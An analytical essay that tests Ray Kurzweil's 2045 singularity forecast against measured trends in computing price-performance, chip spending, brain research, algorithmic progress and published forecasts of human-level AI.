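On Kurzweil's curve, one year's hardware production is close to the total stock, even if hardware lasts forever. Each year's production is 2.7 times the previous year's, so all earlier production together adds only about 60% to the latest year's. Including it would bring the date forward by less than six months.

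The choice matters more when growth is slower. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years and machines lasted five years, the stock would be about 2.8 times one year's production, and the date would come three years earlier. The objection is right in principle, but correcting the error would move Kurzweil's forecast slightly earlier.

### Is the "millionfold" of 2024 the same quantity?

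Later versions of the forecast keep the 2045 date but apply the billionfold figure to different things. In 2011 Kurzweil expected "the intelligence of our human machine civilization" to have expanded a billionfold by 2045, according to IEET's *Ray Kurzweil on the Coming Singularity* (2011). The original forecast was similar but counted only one year's new machines. In Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, he says that humans will multiply their "effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with AI. This version counts the intelligence of people who have merged with machines, so it would presumably exclude computers not connected to anyone's brain.

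In the 2024 book, the number falls to "many millions-fold". Kurzweil expects that when people first connect their brains to the cloud in the 2030s, the nonbiological parts of their minds will start with thousands of times the capacity of the biological parts.

The 2005 criterion divides a year's new hardware by the capacity of all human brains, while the 2024 figure divides an enhanced mind by its own biological part. The two would agree only if people shared a year's new computing equally and connected all of it to their brains. A trillion dollars is $100 for each of ten billion people. If $1,000 bought 10^26 cps, then $100 would buy 10^25, or a billion brains' worth. With the formula's actual value for 2045, $100 would buy 24 million brains' worth, which fits the 2024 figure of "many millions-fold" much better than a billion does. This may be a coincidence, because Kurzweil gives no calculation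 where he introduces the 2024 figure.

The 2024 target is far easier to reach. In that book, Kurzweil's doubling time is about 16 months, and he presents the long-term trend as roughly a plain exponential. If $1,000 bought 10^16 cps in 2023 and the amount doubled every 16 months, it would buy about 9 × 10^20 cps in 2045. A million brains' worth of computing would then cost about $11,000. A trillion dollars would add only about 9,000 times humanity's capacity in a year, or about 1/100,000 of the 2005 criterion.

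Kurzweil's later numbers are consistent with 2045. Going from a thousandfold to a millionfold increase takes ten doublings, or about 13 years at 16 months each, so a connection made in the early 2030s would reach a millionfold around 2045. But he originally arrived at the date using different numbers. He defined 2045 by a billionfold increase, which would arrive around 2067 at the pace he gives in 2024.

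## Has computing power per dollar followed Kurzweil's curve?

Computing has become far cheaper, but more slowly than Kurzweil's curve requires. By his count, the doubling time fell from three years to one during the twentieth century, and his formula puts it at less than 11 months by 2023. Independent measurements since 2005 mostly give doubling times of about two to four years, and the chips on sale in 2023 fell short of his milestone for that year unless counted in the most generous way.

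### The twentieth-century record

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to the personal computers of 2006. He rated the early machines by how fast they could add and the later ones by standard test programs, then linked the ratings into one series. The cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850, when clerks calculated by hand, and 2006.

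Nordhaus confirms that computing power per dollar was doubling about once a year at the end of the twentieth century, but he doesn't find a smooth acceleration. His regression shows almost no progress before the Second World War and a sharp break around 1944. Progress slowed in the 1970s and sped up again after 1985. He warns that the figures before 1945 may contain large errors, so the disagreement with Kurzweil about the early decades is hard to settle.

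Nagy and colleagues, who rejected a plain exponential for all six of their trends, also tested Kurzweil's double exponential. They used only record-setting technologies and scored each curve on its fit, with a penalty for extra parameters. Two exponentials joined at a break scored better than a hyperbola in five of the six cases, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four. They considered the differences too small to choose between the curves. They also found that the curves lie close together over the years covered by the data but diverge widely beyond them, so a good fit to the twentieth century is little evidence that a curve is accurate for 2023.

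### Slower progress since 2005

In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended Nordhaus's work to 2022. They matched chip prices to scores on standard benchmarks for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers. They also analysed graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for video games and now used for AI. The table converts both studies' rates of price decline into doubling times and adds Epoch AI's newer figure for AI chips.

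| Period | Hardware | Measured doubling time | Kurzweil's formula, mid-period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | Calculators | over 100 years | 4.1 years (in 1900) |
| 1945–55 | Computers | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1955–65 | Computers | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1965–75 | Computers | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1975–85 | Computers | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1985–95 | Computers | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
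| 1995–2006 | Computers | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |
| 2005–15 | CPUs | 3.4 years | 1.1 years |
| 2006–15 | GPUs | 2.1 years | 1.1 years |
| 2015–22 | CPUs | 21 years | 1.0 years |
| 2015–22 | GPUs | 3.7 years | 1.0 years |
| 2023–25 | AI chips | 1.7 years | 0.9 years |

The 21-year figure exaggerates the slowdown because it averages four benchmarks, including one on which computing became more expensive after 2015. On the benchmark that improved fastest, the doubling time was about six years. Even so, Coyle and Hampton find that the cost of CPU computing fell only about a hundredfold between 2000 and 2022, whereas Kurzweil's formula implies a fall of about two millionfold. The cost of GPU computing fell faster, but AI Impacts found in 2017 that the price of the cheapest 32-bit computing was falling tenfold only every 10 to 16 years, compared with every four years over the previous quarter-century.

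Part of the explanation is the end of Dennard scaling, which the Google engineer Norm Jouppi dates to about 2004. Until then, smaller transistors could run at a lower voltage, so a chip of a given size could do more work with the same power. Once engineers could no longer lower the voltage enough, faster chips became too hot. Manufacturers stopped raising clock speeds and put several processors on each chip instead. Extra processors help only with work that can run in parallel, so GPUs and the AI that runs on them benefited more than ordinary software.

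The most recent measurement is Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, which covers 24 AI chips and weights them by how much buyers spent on each. From 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, which means it doubled about every 1.7 years, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Even the fastest rate in that range is slower than Kurzweil's formula, and at 1.7 years per doubling, his billionfold criterion would be met around 2090. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That later pace is close to Kurzweil's, but it covers only about 18 months and one change of chip generation.

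### The milestone for 2023

Kurzweil's formula predicts that $1,000 would buy 10^16 cps in 2023 and about 10^17 in 2026. Both predictions can now be checked, but the result depends on what counts as a calculation. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit arithmetic, which represents numbers to about seven significant digits. AI software often uses much less precise numbers, such as 4-bit numbers, which have only 16 possible values. A chip can process many more of these per second.

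The next table compares chips with the formula's values of 1.1 × 10^16 for 2023 and 1.1 × 10^17 for 2026. It uses manufacturers' peak speeds and launch prices for the three RTX and RX graphics cards. The H100 and GB300 have no official list price, so their prices are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Year | Chip | Arithmetic | Operations per second for $1,000 | Short of the formula by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
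| 2023 | AMD RX 7600, $269 | 32-bit | 8.1 × 10^13 | 130 |
| 2023 | Nvidia RTX 4090, $1,599 | 32-bit | 5.2 × 10^13 | 210 |
| 2023 | Nvidia RTX 4090, $1,599 | 4-bit | 8.3 × 10^14 | 13 |
| 2023 | Nvidia H100, $30,000 | 32-bit | 2.2 × 10^12 | 4,800 |
| 2023 | Nvidia H100, $30,000 | 8-bit | 6.6 × 10^13 | 160 |
| 2026 | Nvidia RTX 5090, $1,999 | 32-bit | 5.2 × 10^13 | 2,100 |
| 2026 | Nvidia RTX 5090, $1,999 | 4-bit | 8.4 × 10^14 | 130 |
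| 2026 | Nvidia GB300 | 4-bit | 3.6 × 10^14 | 310 |

No chip in the table reaches the formula's value. The RTX 4090 comes closest, within a factor of 13, if 4-bit operations count as calculations. Its successor, the RTX 5090, offers almost exactly the same performance per dollar at both precisions, while the formula's value rose tenfold between 2023 and 2026.

Some of the shortfall is due to prices rather than technology, because Nvidia earns large profit margins on its chips. Google's TPU v6e, priced at what Google pays to have it made, gives about 4.5 × 10^14 8-bit operations per second for $1,000, but the 2026 value is still 240 times higher. Because of inflation, the shortfalls would be roughly half as large if Kurzweil meant dollars of 2000. However, the table overstates computing power per dollar, because it leaves out the price of the computer that the chip or card needs around it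 and uses peak speeds that real programs seldom reach.

A caveat in Kurzweil's 2001 essay could change the verdict. He wrote that his values from 2000 onwards assume the kind of calculation that takes place in neural connections, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional computing. A conventional computer would therefore need only a hundredth of the stated value, or about 10^14 cps for $1,000 in 2023. The RX 7600 falls about a quarter short of that at 32 bits. *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds the same card to Kurzweil's chart and concludes that his trend held from 1900 to 2023.

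The discount shouldn't apply to 4-bit results, though. Chip designers made neural calculations cheap by using low-precision arithmetic on specialized circuits, so counting 4-bit operations and then dividing the target by 100 would count the same saving twice. A fairer method is to compare 32-bit speeds with the lower target and 4-bit speeds with the full one. On the first comparison, the RTX 4090 was short by a factor of two in 2023 and the RTX 5090 by a factor of 21 in 2026. On the second, they were short by factors of 13 and 130. With or without the discount, the shortfall grew about tenfold in three years.

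The formula has no hundredfold jump at 2000, so it is also unclear how much of the discount it includes. Kurzweil wrote in the same essay that a million instructions per second per $1,000 were being added every day. At the formula's growth rate, that implies a conventional level of about 6 × 10^8 for 2001. The formula gives about seven times that level, rather than 100 times. This is only a rough check based on a rounded figure, but it suggests that the lower target is too lenient.

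Kurzweil's later figures also fall short of his formula. In a talk he put a Google computer at 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.3 × 10^14 for $1,000, about one-eightieth of the formula's value for 2023. *Halfway to the Singularity*, an essay critical of his forecasts, also finds that his own data fall two orders of magnitude short. It predicts that $1,000 will buy only 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second in 2045, which seems too pessimistic. At the rate of growth Epoch AI measured, Kurzweil's 2023 figure would reach about 8 × 10^17 by then.

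The 2024 book's chart of the best price-performance achieved between 1939 and 2023 shows roughly a plain exponential. Kurzweil writes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity", citing the 11,200-fold gain since the 2005 book. But his formula gives a gain of about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. By his own numbers, the acceleration he forecast did not happen, since an 11,200-fold gain over those 18 years is a doubling every 16 months, slower than the 14.5 months the formula gives for 2000.

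### What came after Moore's law?

Kurzweil never expected Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, to last. He argued in 2001 that each computing technology follows an S-curve, and that a new technology takes over as the old one levels off. In his account, electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, then vacuum tubes, separate transistors and finally integrated circuits. A chain of S-curves can therefore look like one continuous exponential. In remarks transcribed on the web page *Ray Kurzweil*, he says that nobody looking at his chart can tell where one type of hardware ends and the next begins.

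Kurzweil predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019, when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide. He thought the obvious next step was to replace flat chips with three-dimensional circuits, like the brain's, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes.

Manufacturers still fit more transistors on each new generation of chips, but they have fallen behind the pace of Moore's law. In slides from 2026, the computer scientist John Hennessy refers to a "Post Moore's Law Era" in which the gap will probably widen, particularly for memory. He lists dense three-dimensional stacking as a future technology, with cooling, connections between layers, reliability and manufacturing yield as its challenges. Memory chips are already stacked, and this high-bandwidth memory supplies AI processors with more data per second but doesn't shorten the wait for any single piece of data. Kurzweil was therefore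 roughly right about when Moore's law would falter, but the successor he named was not ready.

Chip designers turned instead to specialized flat chips. *Moore's Law over 125 years* (2023), an investor's blog post, treats the move from CPUs to GPUs, and then to chips made only for neural networks, as the latest in the series of handovers. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, which works out to a doubling roughly every 21 months.

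But these are still integrated circuits made of silicon transistors. They are better suited to one kind of work, and part of their gain comes from using less precise numbers. That part will run out, because going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, and two more would leave each number with a single bit.

Past shifts from one computing technology to the next are some evidence that another will follow, especially as progress continued through wars and recessions. But Kurzweil counts at least four shifts, which is a small sample, and he identified them afterwards. A chart of the best machines of each period also leaves out the technologies that failed to take over. When an old technology levels off, companies have a reason to look for a replacement, but that doesn't create one. The replacement may be late, as may have happened in 1975–85, when the doubling time in Nordhaus's data rose to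 more than three years.

Three-dimensional chips, for example, are hard to cool because each added layer produces heat without adding much surface to remove it. Demand for faster chips doesn't change that. Kurzweil's curve also requires each new computing technology to improve faster than the last, so an unbroken series of successors wouldn't be enough.

### Cheaper computing and more spending

The world's total computing power has grown much faster than computing power per dollar, because companies have also spent more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If performance per dollar grew 1.49-fold a year, spending grew about 1.7-fold a year.

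Kurzweil's assumptions give nearly the same total growth, but from a different mix of price-performance and spending. His formula has price-performance growing 2.2-fold a year in the mid-2020s, and he expected spending to rise tenfold between 2005 and 2030, or about 10% a year. Together these give 2.4-fold growth a year in new computing power. Recent growth in AI computing has nearly matched his projection, but more than half of it came from higher spending.

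The two causes are hard to separate completely. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared Moore's law, in which costs fall steadily with time, with Wright's law, in which they fall as cumulative production rises. Both laws predicted costs almost equally well because production had grown exponentially. If cumulative production is what lowers costs, heavy spending now will make future chips cheaper, and a fall in spending would also slow improvements in computing power per dollar.

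Of the assumptions behind the 2045 date, the one that has held up best is that the world spends $1 trillion a year on computing. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to $39 billion spent on AI chips in 2023 and $196 billion in 2025, in 2025 dollars. Large AI and cloud companies are the main buyers. The 2025 total is about a fifth of Kurzweil's trillion, but it excludes servers, buildings, electricity and every other kind of computer. If spending on AI chips grew 1.7-fold a year, it alone would reach $1 trillion around 2028 or 2029.

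The extra spending has not made up for the shortfall in computing power per dollar. At the late-2025 rate, a year's AI chips would add about 4 × 10^22 8-bit operations per second, equivalent to four million brains by Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 calculations per second per brain. His formula gives about 11 billion brains for 2026, with a trillion dollars of spending.

Construction time and electricity supply limit how long total computing power can keep growing at this pace. The largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt of power, about as much as a million American homes use, and Epoch AI estimates that a site of that size takes about two years to build. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, chip makers will be selling more than six times as much computing power per quarter when a site begun today opens. Companies therefore need to secure land and electricity well before they need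 the chips, and chips already sold may sit idle until a site is ready.

Memory is another constraint. Arithmetic speed is the easiest aspect of chip performance to improve, according to Hennessy's slides, but processors must wait when memory can't deliver data fast enough. Peak operations per dollar can therefore rise much more than useful work per dollar. Kurzweil's measure, calculations per second, doesn't account for this difference.

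Finance sets a firmer limit on the growth of computing power. If spending on AI chips grew 1.7-fold a year from its late-2025 level, it would exceed the present output of the world economy, somewhat over $110 trillion, within about 12 years. Investors will presumably stop increasing their spending this fast long before then. Once spending grows no faster than the economy, total computing power can grow only slightly faster than price-performance, which Epoch AI estimates is improving by 49% a year.

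## Does intelligence follow from computing power?

Kurzweil expected researchers to find the software for human-level AI largely by studying the brain. They have not, but AI may still reach the human level close to his date of 2029, because developers found a method that needs a great deal of computing and data and very little neuroscience. If it does, the 16-year gap between human-level AI and the Singularity in 2045 becomes harder to explain.

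### Software from brain scans

The 2005 book's argument about software, as AI Impacts reconstructs it, also rests on repeated doublings. The overall resolution of brain scanners in space and time was doubling every year, and databases of scans and models were doubling about as often. Working models of brain regions followed soon after the data. Kurzweil concluded that understanding of the brain was also growing exponentially and would be good enough by the end of the 2020s.

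In his 2006 reply to Kelly, Kurzweil predicted that researchers would learn how the brain's several hundred regions work "within about twenty years", or by about 2026. Neuroscientists are still far from that. But he did not claim that AI had to come from the brain. He conceded that brain research had by then supplied few algorithms, and he offered his forecast as something like a proof that the software could exist within a couple of decades.

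The weak step in Kurzweil's argument is from data to understanding. In 1986 the biologist John White and colleagues published a wiring diagram for all 302 neurons of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Forty years later, nobody has a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does. AI Impacts adds that Kurzweil never measured software progress in years or compared it with hardware progress, so his argument can't show that software and hardware would be ready at the same time.

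### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves made the best-known case against Kurzweil's timetable in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an October 2011 article in MIT Technology Review. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they thought that understanding the brain, copying it, and building something equivalent from scratch were all unlikely to produce the necessary software by 2045.

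Their objection to the first was what they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more". They also thought discovery was too irregular to follow a curve. Extracts in *Existential risk from AI*, a set of online notes, describe slow laboratory work, occasional flashes of insight, and new theories that force scientists to reconsider what they thought was settled.

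They argued that copying a brain would not avoid the problem, because a copy needs a model of how each part behaves. In the article that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* discusses, they offered the analogy that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy does not explain how the bird flies. They also saw no sign that AI software was improving exponentially, and they expected the brake to apply to building an intelligence from scratch as well.

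Cannon (2011) objected in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people can scan and simulate systems they don't understand. The bird analogy is a fair answer, since a scan of the brain's wiring leaves out much of what the neurons do. Cannon's more general claim, that people could build an intelligence without understanding one, has held up better than his example of brain scanning.

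Kurzweil replied in the same magazine, and the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints long passages from both sides. Allen and Greaves had said that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law and would work only until it stopped working. Kurzweil compared it to thermodynamics, in which the behaviour of a gas is predictable even though the path of each molecule is not. The comparison is weak because a gas has an enormous number of molecules obeying the same unchanging rules, while a few companies and inventions can alter the course of computing, as the slowdown since 2005 illustrates.

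Kurzweil had better evidence on software. His full reply, *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*, cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Of that 43-million-fold gain, faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000, so the algorithms doubled in speed about once a year and improved faster than the hardware. This refutes any general claim that software can't improve exponentially. However, the mathematicians already knew exactly what a correct solution looked like, while AI researchers didn't know exactly what would count as intelligence.

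### How much does the genome limit?

Kurzweil's most distinctive argument against the complexity brake came from genetics. Allen and Greaves had stressed how much the brain's circuits vary, and Kurzweil took them to mean that every circuit is unique. He replied that this was impossible because the brain's design cannot contain more information than the genome.

The human genome takes up about 800 million bytes, but much of it is repetition. Kurzweil put its compressed size at 23 million bytes in Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT* and at 30 to 100 million in 2006. The brain has about 100 trillion connections. Recording which of 100 billion neurons each connection leads to would take about 37 bits per connection, or about 460 trillion bytes in total. That is about nine million times the size of a genome compressed to 50 million bytes.

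So the genome can't list each connection. Kurzweil concluded that it specifies processes that start partly random and then organize themselves. He also concluded that the brain repeats the same patterns on a huge scale, including about a billion pattern recognizers in the cortex. Experience adds more information, but he pointed out that AI systems can learn from experience too.

The biologist PZ Myers had attacked an earlier version of this argument in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (Freethought Blogs, 2010). He called the case for the brain's simplicity flawed and irrelevant. He also complained that Kurzweil had not measured how much neuroscientists already knew or explained how the brain would be reverse-engineered.

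The size of the genome limits how much design information a brain inherits, which is a good reason to doubt that every circuit is a separate puzzle. But a short description can be very hard to find. A 16-byte encryption key contains almost no information, yet nobody can find one by trying all the possibilities. The genome also works only inside a living cell, and the cell's chemistry carries out much of the brain's construction. Kurzweil showed that the design is compact, which is compatible with Allen and Greaves's claim that it is difficult to discover.

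Maps of neural wiring give a rough idea of how quickly brain science has advanced. The map of the worm's 302 neurons was published in 1986. The next complete map of a much larger adult brain was the fruit fly's, with about 139,000 neurons, which Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues published in 2024. Between those two maps, the number of neurons mapped doubled about every 4.3 years. At that rate, mapping the human brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 80 more years, compared with 19 if the number doubled annually. Two maps are too few to support a forecast, but the pace has been much slower than Kurzweil's yearly doubling, and a map only begins to explain how a brain works.

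### What developers did instead

The leading AI systems of 2026 are not copies of brains. Developers train a large language model by having it predict the next piece of text across trillions of words and adjusting billions of internal numbers (parameters) to improve the predictions. They then train it further on human feedback and on problems whose answers a computer can check. Neurons did inspire artificial neural networks, and early image-recognition networks borrowed from studies of the visual cortex. But in 2017 Google researchers designed the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, for machine translation.

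This history counts against Allen and Greaves's central premise. They wrote that without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity". Developers without that understanding have built systems that write programs and prove theorems, often without knowing how their own models reach an answer. Allen and Greaves could reply that nobody has yet built the software they had in mind, and that their forecast was for 2045. They were right that brain science would not speed up as Kurzweil's forecast required.

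Kurzweil was wrong about the main source of the software but right that plentiful computing would help people find it. In his 2011 reply, he had already remarked that much of AI had progressed "without significant insight" into how the brain does similar things. The genome argument also has a modern parallel. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, which can reproduce the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, consists mainly of two files of about 300 lines each. Running them produces a trained model with 124 million parameters. A short design plus a lot of learning can produce something very complicated, although those 600 lines depend on large software libraries and advanced chips, much as a genome depends on a cell.

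However, computing power alone does not determine how intelligent a system is. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training its largest model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. By Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's capacity, one brain would need 120 years to do that many, yet the model still fell well short of an educated adult in many ways. Generating ten word fragments a second with the model takes about a thousandth of that capacity. The model needed more computing than a person to learn but much less to produce text, so a single number for "brain-equivalent" hardware does not predict how much computing either task needs.

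### How fast do algorithms improve?

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing developers need to reach the same performance. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took 44 times less computing by 2019, with the requirement halving every 16 months.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power language models need to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty range of five to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

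*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested individual innovations and found that the gain depends heavily on scale. At small scale, the innovations accounted for less than a hundredfold improvement over the same period, compared with the 22,000-fold implied by the earlier estimate. Including gains that grow with the size of the training run, mostly from the switch to transformers, raised the explained improvement to about 7,000-fold. Much of the measured progress in software therefore came from methods that need a great deal of hardware to produce large gains. None of these studies fully captures newer techniques, such as training models to reason at length before they answer.

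In remarks on the web page *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil says that the overall gain in computation is "hardware times software". If performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, as Epoch AI measured for AI chips, and algorithms improve 2.8-fold, the combined gain is about 4.2-fold. With the low estimate for algorithms, the combined gain is still 2.7-fold, more than the 2.2-fold a year that Kurzweil's formula requires of hardware in the mid-2020s.

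Improvement in algorithms is probably the best defence of Kurzweil's timetable against the disappointing hardware record, but it changes the forecast. His 2045 date is based on raw calculations per second, which better algorithms do not increase. A forecast based on useful work would need evidence that algorithms can keep improving at the same rate for two more decades, and one large change of architecture is weak evidence of that.

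### What can the systems of 2026 do?

The AI results of 2026 would have surprised most critics of 2011. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The best AI score was about 0.5% in spring 2026. By September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), OpenAI's newest model, Astra, scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard supporting software. It scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory. The gap shows how much the measured ability depends on the supporting software, and the foundation did not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

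Open-ended research has proved harder. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished AI research papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a general limit, but they suggest that carrying out experiments and judging what they show are different skills, and a machine would need both to take over research.

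### Forecasts of human-level AI

Kurzweil's 2029 forecast was far from the consensus when he published it in 1999. By his own account on the same web page, about 80% of the several hundred experts at a Stanford conference in 2000 agreed that human-level AI would come, but they expected it to take a century. His date is now near the early end of published forecasts, which differ partly because they are about different events.

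The forecasting website Metaculus has two questions about when AI will meet certain criteria. The easier one, on "weakly general" AI, requires a single system to pass a form of Turing test (in which judges try to tell a machine from a person), do well on a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game. The harder one adds a tougher Turing test, expert-level questions, programming, and using a robot to assemble a complicated model car. In July 2026 the median forecasts were August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one.

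For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong records on earlier forecasting questions. It asked about AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming that happens, the median dates were 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The experts' overall probability for 2050 is therefore nearer 40% than 50%. The institute also says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is underestimating progress.

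Forecasts of when machines will outperform people depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, AI Impacts asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and separately when they could do so for every occupation. The answers, which Grace and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, were 69 years apart, though an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks.

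| Forecast | Event | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | none | August 2028 |
| Kurzweil | AI matches human intelligence | none | by 2029 |
| Metaculus | General AI, including robotics | none | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI beats top professionals at non-physical work | arrival before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | same | same | 2050 |
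| Grace and colleagues | Machines better and cheaper at every task | no major disruption to science | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | same | 2116 |
| Kurzweil | Singularity | none | 2045 |

Only the last row is about the singularity. The others concern AI that equals or outperforms people, which Kurzweil regards as a step towards it. A forecaster who gives 2047 for human-level AI is placing that step 18 years later than Kurzweil does, not agreeing with his 2045 date for the singularity.

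The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts the automation of AI research instead. One of its milestones is an AI that can do all the programming at an AI company. One of the trends that bear on when this might happen is the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimate that this length doubles every four to four and a half months. In the group's original scenario, superhuman programming arrives in early 2027 and superintelligence about a year later. The group has since revised its dates, but the scenario shows how short the interval could be if AI speeds up AI research.

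### Why wait from 2029 to 2045?

Kurzweil's growth curves show no jump in 2029, when he expects human-level AI. His rule that the pace of progress doubles every decade means it would only triple between 2029 and 2045. If research instead ran ten times faster from 2029, those 16 years would bring 160 years' worth of progress at today's speed.

A page on the Lifeboat Foundation's website argues that Kurzweil's 2045 date is too late because people will be "swimming in computational capacity" long before then, and hardware is not what is delaying the singularity's benefits. It also says he should not have counted neurons that do no reasoning, or the billions of people who are barely getting by. Those corrections matter little, since cutting the estimate of humanity's total capacity tenfold would bring his date forward by only about two years. The argument about hardware is much stronger, because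 if software is what holds AI back, a breakthrough could come whenever someone finds the right software.

Kurzweil answered in 2003 that machines equal to ordinary humans would not immediately bring very fast development. This is reasonable if the machines are few and no more capable than ordinary people, most of whom could not design a better computer chip. The failed research projects that Kirgis and colleagues describe also suggest that AI could match people at many jobs before it can lead research.

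But developers can copy a trained model, so AI systems would not stay few for long. At the late-2025 rate, the AI chips sold in a year have the computing power of four million brains. If sales keep growing at their recent pace, that figure will pass 100 million in 2029. AI systems are also unlikely to have merely ordinary abilities. They are already far better than most people at mathematics and programming, the skills most useful for improving AI, though they remain worse at some things any adult can do. His answer could explain a delay of several years, especially if experiments and chip factories slow progress, but 16 years seems long.

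The gap makes more sense under his 2024 definition of the singularity as a merger of people and machines. Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, a Romanian news report, cites his forecast that nanobots will make the connection by entering the brain through its capillaries. Today's brain implants require surgery and connect to a tiny fraction of the brain's neurons. Even with superhuman AI to design the devices, researchers would have to test them in people, and new medical treatments often take a decade or more to reach patients. Under this definition, the date depends on biology and medicine, so it is hard to predict from the growth of computing power.

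OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said on a podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity", according to Fortune (2026). Fortune explains the term as the point where AI surpasses humans. Kurzweil's 2045 date is for a more demanding event, so Altman's remark doesn't conflict with it.

Kurzweil has become more confident in his 2029 date for human-level AI but has not moved his 2045 date for the Singularity. In a 2024 interview with Science Friday, he said that AI would probably pass the Turing test before 2029, but that he was "sticking with" 2045. On a later podcast, quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he said people would not be convinced in 2026 that human-level AI had arrived, but might be in 2027 or 2028. If it arrives before 2029 and the Singularity still comes in 2045, the gap between them will be longer than 16 years.

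The Korean journalist Cha reported in *커즈와일 “2032년 이후 노화 사망 사라질 것”* that Kurzweil told a conference in San Francisco in April 2026 that human-level AI would certainly arrive by 2029. He also predicted that from 2032 medical progress would add a full year of life expectancy for every year people live, and that deaths from ageing would disappear. That would be a profound change in human life 13 years before the singularity he predicts for 2045.

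## Does the history of invention point to a date?

Kurzweil also relies on a record much longer than the history of computing. Early in *The Singularity Is Near*, he charts major events from the origin of life to the personal computer and shows that the intervals between them have shrunk. He titled the chart "Countdown to Singularity" but did not use it to calculate 2045. Extending its line gives a different date and a true mathematical infinity.

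### A straight line towards the present

The chart's horizontal axis shows how long ago an event happened, and its vertical axis shows how much time passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic. Thousands of years passed between the invention of agriculture and the wheel, but only decades between the telephone and the computer. The points lie close to a straight line with a slope of 1, so an event ten times as old as another was followed by a gap about ten times as long.

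If each gap between events is half the time left until some date T, an event 1,000 years before T is followed by gaps of 500 years, 250, 125 and so on. Infinitely many events then fit in before T, just as a hyperbola can double infinitely many times before a finite date. Kurzweil's chart counts time back from the present, so T is the present. Read literally, the chart has a mathematical singularity at the moment it was drawn, though it can't show that moment because a logarithmic axis has no zero.

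In *The Singularity*, a Washington Monthly post from September 2005, the blogger Kevin Drum pointed out the problem. He agreed with Kurzweil about the prospects for AI, but noted that the chart stopped about 30 years before the present. Extending the line to August 2005 implied that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart, and so, he wrote, the singularity should be "right on our doorstep".

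In a 2006 email to Kelly, who had reprinted the extended chart, Kurzweil called it "utterly invalid" to extend a line on a chart with a logarithmic time axis. He argued that the chart shows only that change has sped up in the past, and that a forecast needs a linear time axis. He had drawn such a chart of how many years communication technologies, from the telephone to the mobile phone, took to reach mass use.

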